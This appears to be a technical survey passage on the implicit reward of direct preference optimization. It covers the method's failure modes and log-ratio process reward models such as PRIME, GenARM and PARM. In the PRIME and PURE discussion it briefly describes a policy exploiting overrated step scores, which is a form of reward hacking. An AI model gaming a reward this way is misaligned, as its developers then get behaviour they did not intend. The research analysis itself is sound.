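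*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that minimising the DPO loss drives the implicit reward gap of every training pair to infinity when the model can adjust each answer's probability separately and no answer appears in more than one pair. β can slow this growth but can't prevent it. In reinforcement learning, β scales a penalty for moving away from the reference model, but in the DPO loss it only multiplies the log-ratio.

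They argue that this setting is more realistic than it looks, because a model has billions of weights and far fewer labels to fit. Stopping training early keeps the gap finite, but its size depends on how long training ran as well as on how strongly people prefer one response. A choice that 55% of people would make and one that 99% would make may each get only one label, and both can end up with the same gap. Best-of-N is unaffected if the responses are still ranked correctly, but token-level steering exponentiates the log-ratio, so the distortion changes the token probabilities.

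Explicit reward models have the same weakness. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes drift towards certainty as a common failure of reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. But developers can clip or rescale an explicit model's scores before using them, and reinforcement learning still penalizes the policy for diverging from the reference model.

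### Copying the reward from an explicit model

The remedy that Fisch and colleagues propose is to train an explicit reward model first and then make the log-ratio match it. For two answers to the same prompt, their distillation loss is

loss = [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β (log-ratio of y₁ − log-ratio of y₂)]²

If the explicit model scores the eight-minute answer 1.39 points higher, the loss is zero when the implicit reward gives the same gap, and a larger gap now raises the loss. The pairs need no labels, and the explicit model can score them all in advance. If the reward is exact and the pairs cover every possible answer, minimising this loss gives the optimal policy of the standard objective, whether or not preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

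To test the method, the team trained a reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to relabel the data, then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The reward model scored the longer summary higher in 61% of all pairs, so the sets that favoured short summaries were misleading. On sets where the longer summary won half the time or less, every version of distillation beat DPO. The best version on those sets used five explicit reward models with different length biases. For each example, it trained the policy to match the model closest to the policy's current implicit reward, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

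That version relied on knowing which bias to vary. An ensemble made from checkpoints of a single training run brought no gain. On ordinary helpfulness data the benefit was small, and the ensemble won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%. These results also concern the text the policies wrote. Anyone who only wants to score complete answers already has the explicit reward model by this stage and gains little from copying it into a log-ratio.

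### Answers missing from the data

The DPO loss compares only two answers, so probability taken from the rejected answer may go to answers outside the pair instead of the preferred one. Xu, Fu and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and one labelled pair in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024).

| Answer | Reference model | A policy that minimises the DPO loss | Log-ratio |
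|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 |
| Rejected | 0.5 | 0 | −∞ |
| Not in the data | 0 | 0.9 | +∞ |

The loss is zero because the rejected answer has lost all its probability, but the log-ratio ranks an answer that nobody has judged above the preferred one. The optimal policy in reinforcement learning can't favor that answer, because its formula multiplies by the reference probability, which is zero for the third answer. The problem is smaller with a softmax, which never gives an exact zero, but the third answer's log-ratio would still be 6.8 if its reference probability were 0.001.

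Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each. DPO raised the probability of one answer that was not in the data from 0.11 to 0.23. An explicit reward model overrated such answers too, but PPO kept their probabilities low because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, showed that this problem can occur even when the implicit reward is almost exact on every answer the reference model produces. Suppose β is 1 and the implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both of the covered answers. Their ranking is still correct, but their total probability is only exp(−0.1), or 90.5%, so the third answer gets the other 9.5%. With β at 0.1, the same error would leave them with 37% and give the third answer 63%.

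They proved that DPO's shortfall against the optimal policy is at most proportional to C × √ε, where ε is the average squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's answers, and C is the largest factor by which any policy could raise an answer's probability above the reference model's. C is enormous for a language model. The six-word eight-minute egg answer has a probability of 0.0016, which a policy could raise to 1, so C is at least 625. Reinforcement learning has a similar bound, but its C covers only policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model.

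Song and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty to DPO and computed it on text that the model generates during training. This text needs no labels. With a 2.8B Pythia model on Reddit summaries, the penalty raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the divergence from 69 to 49. PPO still achieved higher win rates on this task, which suggests to them that coverage may not explain all of its advantage.

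DPO can learn about answers missing from its data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the loss has no mechanism for raising the probability of a good answer that the data lack, which holds if each answer has its own independent probability. Networks share weights between answers, however, and Song and colleagues tested the effect of this sharing. They described each of 100 answers by 16 numbers, made the policy's scores depend only on those numbers, and drew 10,000 comparisons from the first 50 answers. DPO correctly raised the probability of the best answer, which was not among the 50. When they made 500 answers independent of each other, the average probability of the missing ones still rose, but regardless of their quality. The log-ratio for unfamiliar text therefore depends on how similar the network's representation of that text is to its representations of the training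 answers, which fits the strange reversals in the paraphrase experiments.

### Preferences that no score can produce

In 2023, Azar and colleagues objected that DPO leans too heavily on the Bradley–Terry model. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes their alternative, which starts from a more general objective:

maximise E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

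The policy generates y, a fixed source generates y′, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, choosing Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)) gives the same optimum as DPO. This Ψ grows without limit as q approaches 1. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% increases Ψ by about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, so near-certain preferences dominate. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q instead, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) says IPO was intended to reduce overfitting in methods that rely on Bradley–Terry.

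At IPO's ideal optimum, β times the log-ratio is an answer's chance of beating a typical alternative, minus a constant for the prompt. That chance is well defined even if preferences are circular. With finite data, the log-ratio may not match this value, because IPO aims for the same log-ratio gap on every labelled pair. Fisch and colleagues give an example in which people prefer B to A and C to B. IPO puts C's log-ratio two gaps above A's. Adding the label "C preferred to A" should increase confidence in C, but it shrinks the difference to one and a third gaps.

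Three years after this objection, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced the triangle-curl, a measure of how far preferences depart from Bradley–Terry. For three answers A, B and C, it adds the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If each answer has a single score, the sum is zero because every score is added once and subtracted once. The triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over random triples of answers, and it is zero exactly when scores can reproduce the preferences.

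Preferences can fail this test without being circular. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer A to C. The log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A are then 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. Bradley–Terry requires a sum of 0, which would mean 88% preferring A to C. If each pair is equally common, the best-fitting scores predict 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C, and 80% for A over C. The log-ratio then ranks A, B and C correctly but gets the strength of each preference wrong.

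Wills and colleagues bound the gap between the lowest loss DPO can reach and the ideal loss by the sum of two terms. A bigger network can make the first term as small as we like, but the second depends on the triangle-curl and does not change with network size. An explicit reward model that gives each answer one score has the same limit.

### A network that cannot express the reward

Even if preferences follow Bradley–Terry perfectly, the network may be unable to represent the reward behind them as a log-ratio. DPO then fits the closest reward the network can express. Gopalan and colleagues showed how badly this can turn out, using an example in which three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives each answer probability 1/3.

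The first answer's log-ratio is θ above the third's, and the second's is θ below the third's. Raising either the first or the second therefore lowers the other by the same amount relative to the third. The true rewards of the first and second answers are 1 and 2 points above the third's, but no θ can put both log-ratios above the third's. The θ that DPO learns depends on how often labellers compared each pair, because the loss weights each pair by its number of comparisons. The table shows the results for β = 1 with unlimited, noise-free preference data.

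| Comparisons in the data | θ | First (reward 2) | Second (reward 3) | Third (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Nearly all first against third | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| Nearly all first against second | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

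In the second row, labellers correctly preferred the first answer to the third, and DPO raised θ to fit that preference. This lowered the probability of the second answer, which is the best of the three but hardly appeared in the comparisons, and left the tuned model worse than the reference model. Labellers would prefer the second answer to the first 73% of the time, but the implicit reward predicts 12%.

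Gopalan and colleagues point out that every answer here has a reference probability of one third, so good coverage isn't enough to make DPO work. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' bound, which also assumes a small error ε. A network that can't express the reward violates that assumption even when coverage is good.

In the last row, reinforcement learning finds the best policy this network allows, but the policy's log-ratio wrongly ranks the third answer above the first, because the network must lower the first answer's probability to raise the second's. So a reward read from two models can misorder answers even when the tuned model is as good as its network permits.

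Their fix, AuxDPO, gives every training answer an extra adjustable number δ, which the DPO loss adds to its implicit reward. The δs are meant to absorb the part of the reward that the network can't express, so that it no longer pulls θ in the wrong direction. A penalty keeps them from taking over the rest. It pushes the following average towards zero:

average over training answers of δ × (gradient of log π_ref for that answer)

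The gradient measures how changing each weight would change the answer's log-probability. In the example it is 1 for the first answer, −1 for the second and 0 for the third, so the first two must have equal δs. With δs of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 and θ at −0.5, the totals are 1, 2 and 0, which match all three reward gaps. The solution is now the same whichever pairs labellers compared most, as long as all three pairs appear. θ still does not reach −1, because the derivation assumes a large β, where the two solutions converge.

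The team also compared AuxDPO with DPO, IPO and another variant on real models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to chemistry. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. With training on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. In a second test, on pairs of answers, AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and training data.

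The test on pairs compared the tuned model's own scores for the two answers, not its log-ratio, so it doesn't show that AuxDPO makes a better implicit reward. Since training discards the δs at the end, the log-ratio may well lack part of the reward, as it does in the example. The practical method also follows the theory only loosely. A network has far more weights than a dataset has answers, so enforcing the constraint strictly would usually force every δ to zero. The practical version only penalises violations, so the δs might help in some other way, such as by absorbing mislabelled pairs.

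The same network can be flexible enough to fit every label, as Fisch and colleagues describe, and still too rigid to fit the reward, as Gopalan and colleagues describe. It may have enough weights to push the gap on each training pair towards infinity, but far too few to set the probabilities of all possible answers independently.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Developers who monitor DPO training often see the log-probabilities of both answers fall, including that of the preferred one. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues explain part of this with the same identity that makes the reference model's tokens score below zero on average:

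average of β × log-ratio over the reference model's answers = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The divergence is zero at the start of tuning and positive once the models differ, so the average log-ratio has to fall. In the first egg example, the log-ratios are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, and the average over the reference model's answers is −0.33, even though the tuning was perfect.

This applies to preferred answers especially when developers first fine-tune the reference model on them, as the DPO paper recommends. The reference model then tends to write answers like the preferred ones, so the average log-ratio of the preferred answers has to fall. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped that stage, the implicit rewards of preferred answers stayed above zero. A falling average is therefore not by itself a sign of failure.

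In likelihood displacement, a preferred answer becomes less likely in a way that the identity doesn't require, while the loss still improves because the rejected answer's probability falls more. Fisch and colleagues analysed this in a toy model that chooses every word independently, ignoring order. Suppose its vocabulary is "boil", "for", "eight", "two" and "minutes", each with a probability of 0.2. People prefer "boil for eight minutes" to "boil for two minutes". Only one word differs, so DPO raises the logit of "eight" and lowers that of "two".

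| Text | Before | After shifting the two logits by 2 | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "boil for eight minutes" | 0.0016 | 0.0006 | −0.98 |
| "boil for two minutes" | 0.0016 | 0.00001 | −4.98 |
| "eight eight eight eight" | 0.0016 | 0.243 | 5.02 |

The preferred text scores 4 points higher than the rejected one, as it should. But probability has shifted to "eight" from the other words, and nonsense now gets the highest implicit reward. A real language model takes context into account and won't fail this crudely, but the example explains why displacement tends to be worse when the two answers are similar. It also helps explain why a search for the highest log-ratio needs the target model to propose the candidates.

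Whether displacement is harmful depends on where the probability goes. In Song and colleagues' experiment with shared features, preferred answers also became less likely, but the best answer became more likely. The gap between the two training answers can look the same whether the displacement is harmful or not.

### The case for the log-ratio

These failures don't show that another formula would do better. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) identified a setting in which the log-ratio is the only correct form, and they derived it without starting from reinforcement learning. They treat tuning as a Bayesian update, in which the information needed to turn the reference model into a given target policy π* is the ratio π*/π_ref, normalised to sum to one.

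Suppose that the reference model writes the preferred answers and a worse model, π_l, writes the rejected ones. If the worse model satisfies

π_l ∝ π_ref × (π_ref / π*)^β

then the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is β log(π*/π_ref). Under this condition, Won and colleagues proved that preference training recovers π* only if the reward in the loss is β times the log-ratio, up to a constant. The formula places π_l on the opposite side of the reference model from the target. In the first egg example, where tuning lowered the probability of "Until it is done" from 0.5 to 0.18, the ideal source of rejected answers would give it 0.78.

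In a synthetic test that met the condition, DPO came closer to the target than four alternative losses, including SimPO. On real instruction data, the team found that the labels fit this reading better than one in which they directly reflect the target policy's probabilities. But the theorem assumes that the data cover all answers, so it supports the form of the reward but does not solve the problems of incomplete coverage or finite labels.

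Won and colleagues also offer a more benign explanation for displacement. Tuning can concentrate probability on fewer answers or spread it over more. They argue that teaching a model to follow varied instructions spreads it, so existing answers, including preferred ones, lose probability to a wider range of alternatives. Their experiments suggest that spreading probability helps with general instructions, while concentrating it helps with questions that test knowledge.

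Another line of defence bounds the error. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analysed simple models in which rewards and log-probabilities depend linearly on known features. Apart from a cost that both methods pay for the KL penalty, the error after n comparisons is of the order

√(d_R / n) for reinforcement learning, and d_P / (βn) for DPO

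Here d_R and d_P are the numbers of features that the reward and the policy use. With a suitable β, DPO's error also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the method with fewer features has the advantage. When the features can't express the reward, reinforcement learning keeps a constant extra error. Nika and colleagues find that adjusting β can reduce DPO's extra error.

This can't work for every mix of comparisons. In the second row of the three-answer table, lowering β raises θ = 1/β until the policy always gives the first answer, which has a reward of 2, even though the best answer has a reward of 3. More data of the same kind would not help.

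### Checking a given pair of models

Nobody can detect these failures from the two models alone, but modest amounts of extra data can expose several of them.

Wills and colleagues recommend a measure they call contextual preference accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which tuning raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. This is the same as the accuracy of ranking the two answers in each pair by log-ratio. They proved that it falls short of the best achievable accuracy by at most √(2 × excess loss), where the excess loss is the average DPO loss minus the lowest that any predictor could reach. With an excess of 0.005, the shortfall is at most 10 percentage points. The bound can be loose. In the example with three preferences of 73%, it is 15 points even though the ranking is perfect.

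The best achievable accuracy is below 100% because people disagree. If two labellers agree 73% of the time, as in the InstructGPT data, and are equally likely to disagree on every pair, no scorer can match more than about 84% of individual labels. A log-ratio with 80% accuracy would then be close to the limit, but labeller disagreement alone would not explain an accuracy of 65%.

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the reward gaps, so a developer who plans to steer generation with them should also check calibration by grouping pairs by the preference predicted by the implicit reward and comparing each group with the labels. If people choose the favoured answer only 75% of the time where the model predicts 99%, the gaps are too large. A smaller multiplier may correct this if the gaps are too large by a similar factor everywhere.

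Held-out pairs from the same dataset won't reveal poor coverage, because they resemble the training pairs. A better test is to generate several answers to each prompt with the tuned model, sort them by log-ratio and read the highest-ranked ones. Repetition or nonsense there suggests that training has moved probability to text that the preference pairs don't cover.

Testing the Bradley–Terry assumption requires several people to compare the same three answers in pairs. The log-ratios alone can't test it, because the gaps from the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third back to the first always add up to zero, whatever people prefer. Someone with the training data can also change how often each kind of pair appears and train again. If the ranking of held-out answers changes a lot while the labels stay the same, the log-ratio reflects which pairs were compared as well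 as what people preferred.

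## Late 2024 to 2026: Reward models trained in log-ratio form

Until late 2024, the log-ratio was mostly a by-product of tuning chat models, and other people later used the tuned model and its reference model to score text. Several teams then began to train language models mainly for scoring. These models still assign a probability to every next token, but they don't need to write well. Their developers can choose the data, the loss and even the reference model to suit scoring.

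Some of these teams wanted to grade the steps of a mathematical solution, and others wanted to grade each possible next token during decoding. The log-ratio form suits both purposes because it also scores unfinished answers.

### Scoring steps without step labels

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the complete solution. Training a process reward model usually requires a label for every step, and these labels take a lot of work to produce. Math-Shepherd, an automatic method, labels a step by having a model finish the solution several times from that point and checking the final answers. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 80 continuations.

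Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoided this cost by writing the score of an outcome reward model as a log-ratio:

score of solution y = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The reference model is a frozen copy of the scorer from before training. The training data consists of solutions labelled right or wrong. DPO can use these labels if each right solution has a wrong partner. Cross-entropy, another of the losses they tried, needs no pairs:

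loss = −log σ(score) for a right solution, and −log(1 − σ(score)) for a wrong one

After training, the score of a step is β times the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Taking the same sum over all tokens so far gives a running score for the unfinished solution.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several other ways to avoid step labels. One of them, FreePRM, guesses the labels from whether the final answer was correct.

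### Why the running score predicts the final one

*From r to Q* derived the value formula for an optimal tuned model. Yuan and colleagues proved a related identity that holds for any two language models, whatever loss they were trained with.

The exponential of a finished solution's score, divided by β, is the ratio π / π_ref. This ratio is the product of one factor for the tokens so far and another for the ending. Suppose the reference model finishes the solution in every possible way. The first factor stays the same, and the average of the second is

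Σ π_ref(ending) × [π(ending) / π_ref(ending)] = Σ π(ending) = 1

So the average of the whole ratio equals the factor for the tokens so far. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives

running score = β log (average of exp(final score / β) over the reference model's continuations)

This is a soft average, between the ordinary average of the final scores and the highest of them. Math-Shepherd's labels correspond to these two extremes, because a label records either the share of continuations that end correctly or whether any of them does. Yuan and colleagues argue that labels based on the share underrate steps when the model is too weak to finish them, and labels based on any correct continuation overrate them, so a value in between may be more accurate.

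β determines where the running score falls between the average and the highest score of the possible continuations. Suppose right solutions score one point more than wrong ones, and one in ten continuations from a step is right. With β = 1, the step scores 0.16 points more than a wrong solution, close to the ordinary average of 0.1. With β = 0.05, the value in the experiments, it scores 0.88 points more, and it would still score 0.65 points more if only one continuation in a thousand were right. When β is this small relative to the gap between right and wrong solutions, the running score depends more on whether a right ending exists than on how likely it is.

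The identity also does not guarantee that the final scores are correct. If the scorer overrates a certain kind of finished solution, it will also overrate the steps that lead to it.

### Choosing among 64 solutions

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of about 33,000 mathematics problems, and the team used these to train copies of the same model as scorers, using four losses. To test the scorers, three language models wrote up to 64 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Each solution received the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the team selected the solution with the highest score for each problem.

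The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The last column averages the results for 4, 16 and 64 candidates over all three models. KTO is a loss for individually labeled answers, and RLHFlow-Mistral is a published process reward model.

| Scorer | Mistral 7B, best of 64 | Llama 8B, best of 64 | Llama 70B, best of 64 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
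| Log-ratio, DPO loss | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |
| Log-ratio, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Log-ratio, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd, same training problems | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| RLHFlow-Mistral | 30.2 | 50.6 | 71.2 | 49.1 |
| ArmoRM, an explicit outcome reward model | 23.2 | 49.4 | 71.0 | 46.6 |

The DPO log-ratio had the best average, but its lead over RLHFlow-Mistral was only six or seven problems in 500, and the two scorers had different training data. The comparison with Math-Shepherd is fairer, and the bigger advantage there is in computation. Math-Shepherd used 38.8 times as much as the cross-entropy log-ratio to collect the data and train the scorer.

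More candidates didn't always help. With cross-entropy, the 70B model's result fell from 70.6% with four candidates to 67.2% with 64. Cross-entropy did best with weighted voting, where the team added up the scores of all solutions that reached the same final answer.

Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement, and neither did adding chat or programming data. Yuan and colleagues caution that the step labels contain errors and that another training method might make better use of them.

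The models that became the best scorers got worse at solving problems themselves. The 8B Llama model solved 45.2% of the problems before training, but 25.8% after training as a scorer with the DPO loss and 28.6% with cross-entropy. Only KTO, which produced the worst scorer, improved the model's solve rate, to 46.6%. In their Hamiltonian cycle experiment, Razin and colleagues also found that a model could rank answers well but generate them poorly.

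### PRIME: retraining the scorer during reinforcement learning

Retraining a scorer on the policy's latest answers during reinforcement learning can correct scoring errors that the policy has learned to exploit. An ordinary process reward model would need new step labels in every round, but a log-ratio scorer needs only a label marking each answer right or wrong, and these labels are already collected in reinforcement learning on mathematics. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used them to keep retraining a log-ratio scorer in a method called PRIME.

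The policy, the scorer and the reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned model, so every token's score is zero at first. Each round then works as follows.

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks the final answers, or runs tests if the answer is code. It drops problems on which the policy's success rate is outside a chosen range.
3. The scorer and the reference model compute a score for every token.
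4. The scorer trains on the program's verdicts with the cross-entropy loss.
5. The policy trains on the verdicts and the token scores together.

Leaving out an optional discount for later tokens, the training signal for token t is

(verdict − average verdict on the other three answers) + Σ from t to the end of (token score − average token score in the other three answers)

The main experiment used a 7B Qwen model that averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. After 240 steps of training on verdicts alone, it averaged 36.9%. With PRIME, it averaged 41.0% after 240 steps and 43.9% after 592. PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward. Each PRIME step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so reaching that reward took about half the time. Adding PRIME's token scores to three other reinforcement learning algorithms raised their averages by 1.7 to 3.6 points.

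Retraining the scorer was essential. Cui and colleagues also tried a scorer already trained on 500,000 answers from other models. When they froze it, its accuracy started high but fell as the policy changed. Continuing to update it raised its accuracy, but the policy still did worse than with a scorer that started from zero. They suspect a scorer does best when it learns only from the policy's own answers. With another 7B policy, a larger scorer didn't help. Scorers of 3B, 7B and 14B led to averages of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%.

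### What the token scores contribute

PRIME's gains don't show that the scorer finds the tokens responsible for success. Without discounting or averages to subtract, the token scores from t to the end add up to the score of the whole answer minus the running score before t. The signal is therefore

verdict + score of the whole answer − running score before t

The team also tested a version without the middle term, in which the running score is only a baseline. After 240 steps, the policy averaged 36.0% with verdicts alone, 36.6% with the baseline and 37.8% with the full signal. The signals in the last two versions differ by the same amount at every token of an answer, so the extra 1.2 points, if they aren't noise, must come from adding the scorer's grade for the whole answer.

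Cui and colleagues also describe the token scores as potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged. The best policy does stay the same if the scorer's grades match the verdicts, apart from a scale factor and a constant for each problem. Otherwise, the policy also earns reward for answers that the scorer overrates.

PURE, a competing method, starts from a related objection that adding up imperfect step scores can amplify their errors and let a policy exploit steps with undeservedly high scores, according to the updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). PURE instead gives every step up to the worst one the lowest score in the answer, and gives later steps zero. A log-ratio scorer has some protection because its loss directly trains the sum of the token scores, but the policy can still exploit errors in that sum.

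*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) criticizes PRIME for working only on tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome. The criticism is slightly overstated, since PRIME's reward for code was the share of tests passed. The paper instead trains the scorer on pairs of complete attempts with a DPO-style loss. The scorer rates each of an agent's actions and uses the policy from the previous round as the reference.

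When the team skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied PRIME directly to a pretrained model, the model improved quickly but levelled off after about 50 steps, possibly because its answers had become less varied.

### Scoring next tokens with GenARM

Decoding needs a score for each possible next token, and explicit reward models are badly suited to providing one. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained explicit reward models from seven base models. These reward models correctly ranked 84 to 94% of pairs of complete answers, but only 48 to 60% when given only the first half of each answer, often no better than guessing.

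A decoding method called ARGS nevertheless applies an explicit reward model to unfinished text. Transfer-Q first extends each candidate by 20 tokens, which takes much longer and still leaves the text unfinished. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, trained a scorer for next tokens instead. Its reward is a plain sum of log-probabilities, without a reference model:

r(x, y) = log π_r(y₁ | x) + log π_r(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

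The scorer π_r learns from ordinary preference pairs by minimising

−log σ(β_r log π_r(chosen | x) − β_r log π_r(rejected | x))

This is the DPO loss without the reference terms, and β_r sets the scale of the reward. During decoding, the method multiplies the scorer's probabilities into those of a frozen target model:

new probability of a token ∝ π_target × π_r^(1/β)

Xu and colleagues proved that this form can express any reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Exponentiating the rewards and dividing each result by their total gives the required π_r. In the first egg example, where the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and β and β_r are both 1, the result is the same as tuning with the KL penalty.

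| Answer | Target model | Scorer π_r | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Until it is done" | 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.179 |
| "About eight minutes" | 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.073 | 0.292 |
| "Eight minutes for a firm yolk" | 0.2 | 0.665 | 0.133 | 0.529 |

The scorer represents only the reward, while the target model accounts for how natural each answer is. A perfect scorer could therefore generate terrible text on its own, because it would give two equally good answers the same probability even if one was worded very strangely.

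For the main test, the team trained a 7B scorer on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, starting from the same 7B model that it would later steer. GPT-4 compared the steered model's answers to 300 prompts with those of a DPO model. The comparison also included CARDS, which generates short segments and selects among them with an explicit reward model.

| Method | Wins against DPO | Ties | Losses | Seconds for 128 tokens |
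|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% | 7.7 |
| Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% | 130.5 |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% | 87.1 |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% | 7.3 |

GenARM matched DPO and was as fast as ARGS. Training its scorer took 4% longer than training an explicit reward model of the same size.

In a second test, 7B scorers guided Tulu 2 models of up to 70B that had not been tuned on preferences. GenARM closed more than 70% of the gap between the 70B model and its DPO version when the judge compared both with the 7B model, and between 50% and just over 60% when the judge compared them with GPT-4. ARGS produced gibberish at its usual strength of 1.5, so the team had to reduce it to 0.4.

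GenARM beat best-of-16 head-to-head at every size and generated one answer instead of 16. But when each was compared with GPT-4, best-of-16 had a higher length-corrected win rate than GenARM and even the 70B DPO model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's shorter answers, which the correction favours.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) subtracted a penalty for harmful content from the reward and used the combined score in several decoding methods. Best-of-N again came out ahead, with the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers describe token-level methods as heuristics. GenARM also has the error that comes from normalising at every token.

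### One scorer for several objectives

A user can combine GenARM scorers for different goals, as with log-ratios, but each extra scorer slows generation, and scorers trained separately may combine badly. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single scorer that takes the user's weights for the goals as an input.

PARM freezes the original model's parameters and adds a correction made from small matrices. One of these matrices, usually four by four, depends on the weight the user gives each objective. Each training step draws these weights at random, computes the GenARM loss for each objective and takes the weighted sum of the losses. The scorer therefore learns a range of trade-offs between objectives in one run.

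The team compared PARM with GenARM and with separate DPO models for each objective. In the first test, 7B scorers guided a 65B target model to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. In the second, 1.1B scorers guided a 7B target model to balance helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. "Range" measures how good and varied the achievable trade-offs are, and "match" measures how closely the rewards follow the requested weights.

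| Scorers | Range, 65B target | Match, 65B target | Range, 7B target | Match, 7B target | Seconds for 512 tokens, 7B target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate DPO models | 96.6 | 2.94 | 42.9 | 0.92 | 59.0 |
| Separate GenARM scorers | 114.8 | 1.81 | 44.4 | 0.93 | 48.4 |
| PARM | 121.7 | 3.46 | 82.1 | 1.42 | 39.0 |

PARM did best on every measure, but part of its lead over GenARM may come from the settings. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Lin and colleagues trained both GenARM scorers with β_r = 0.01, whereas the GenARM team had used 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. β_r affects how strongly a scorer changes the probabilities, so the same nominal weights can produce a different balance. Explicit reward models did all the grading, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice the improvement.

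*UniARM* (2026) is another attempt at a single scorer that serves several objectives. It describes its predecessors as mixing at different points, with GenARM combining the outputs of separate scorers and PARM combining sets of parameters inside one scorer.

### Is the reference model needed?

In theory, a scorer doesn't need a reference model, because log-probabilities and log-ratios can express equivalent rewards. But their scores differ at the start of training. With a reference model, every score starts at zero, so an untrained pair leaves the target model unchanged. Without one, a response's initial score is its log-probability under an ordinary language model. If an untrained GenARM scorer steered an identical target at β = 1, it would square the target's probabilities and renormalize them. The probabilities of the three egg answers would change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.66, 0.24 and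 0.11, making the vague answer even more likely. Any part of the initial score that training doesn't change remains as a preference for common wording.

In practice, this preference did little harm in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues trained DPO scorers with and without a reference model and tested each both ways. Averaged over the three generating models and three numbers of candidates, the scorer that used a reference in both training and testing chose a correct answer for 50.4% of problems, compared with 50.3% for the scorer that never used one. Even the log-probabilities of the original 8B Llama model, with no training as a scorer, reached 45.8%, about the same as the KTO log-ratio.

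On RewardBench, by contrast, DPO models had done worse without their reference models. One likely reason is that RewardBench pairs often mix answers from different models, so log-probability partly measures how familiar each answer's style is. In the mathematics test, one model writes all the candidates for a problem, and a step to which a good mathematical model gives a low probability may well be wrong. Yuan and colleagues add that a capable reference model already gives good steps a high probability, so dividing by it can hide useful information.

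Removing the reference model also changes what the running score means. The soft-average identity still holds if the reference is a uniform distribution, but the average is then over continuations made of random tokens. The score may rank solutions well, but it no longer estimates how well a real model would finish them.

How much computing time is saved by dropping the reference model depends on the generator. In best-of-N, the reference model added about 50% to the total with a 7B Mistral generator, but only 10% with the 70B Llama model. For decoding, Xu and colleagues present independence from any base model as an advantage over DPO. But emulated fine-tuning had already used tuned–untuned pairs to steer other models, so the main gain is running one fewer model at each token.

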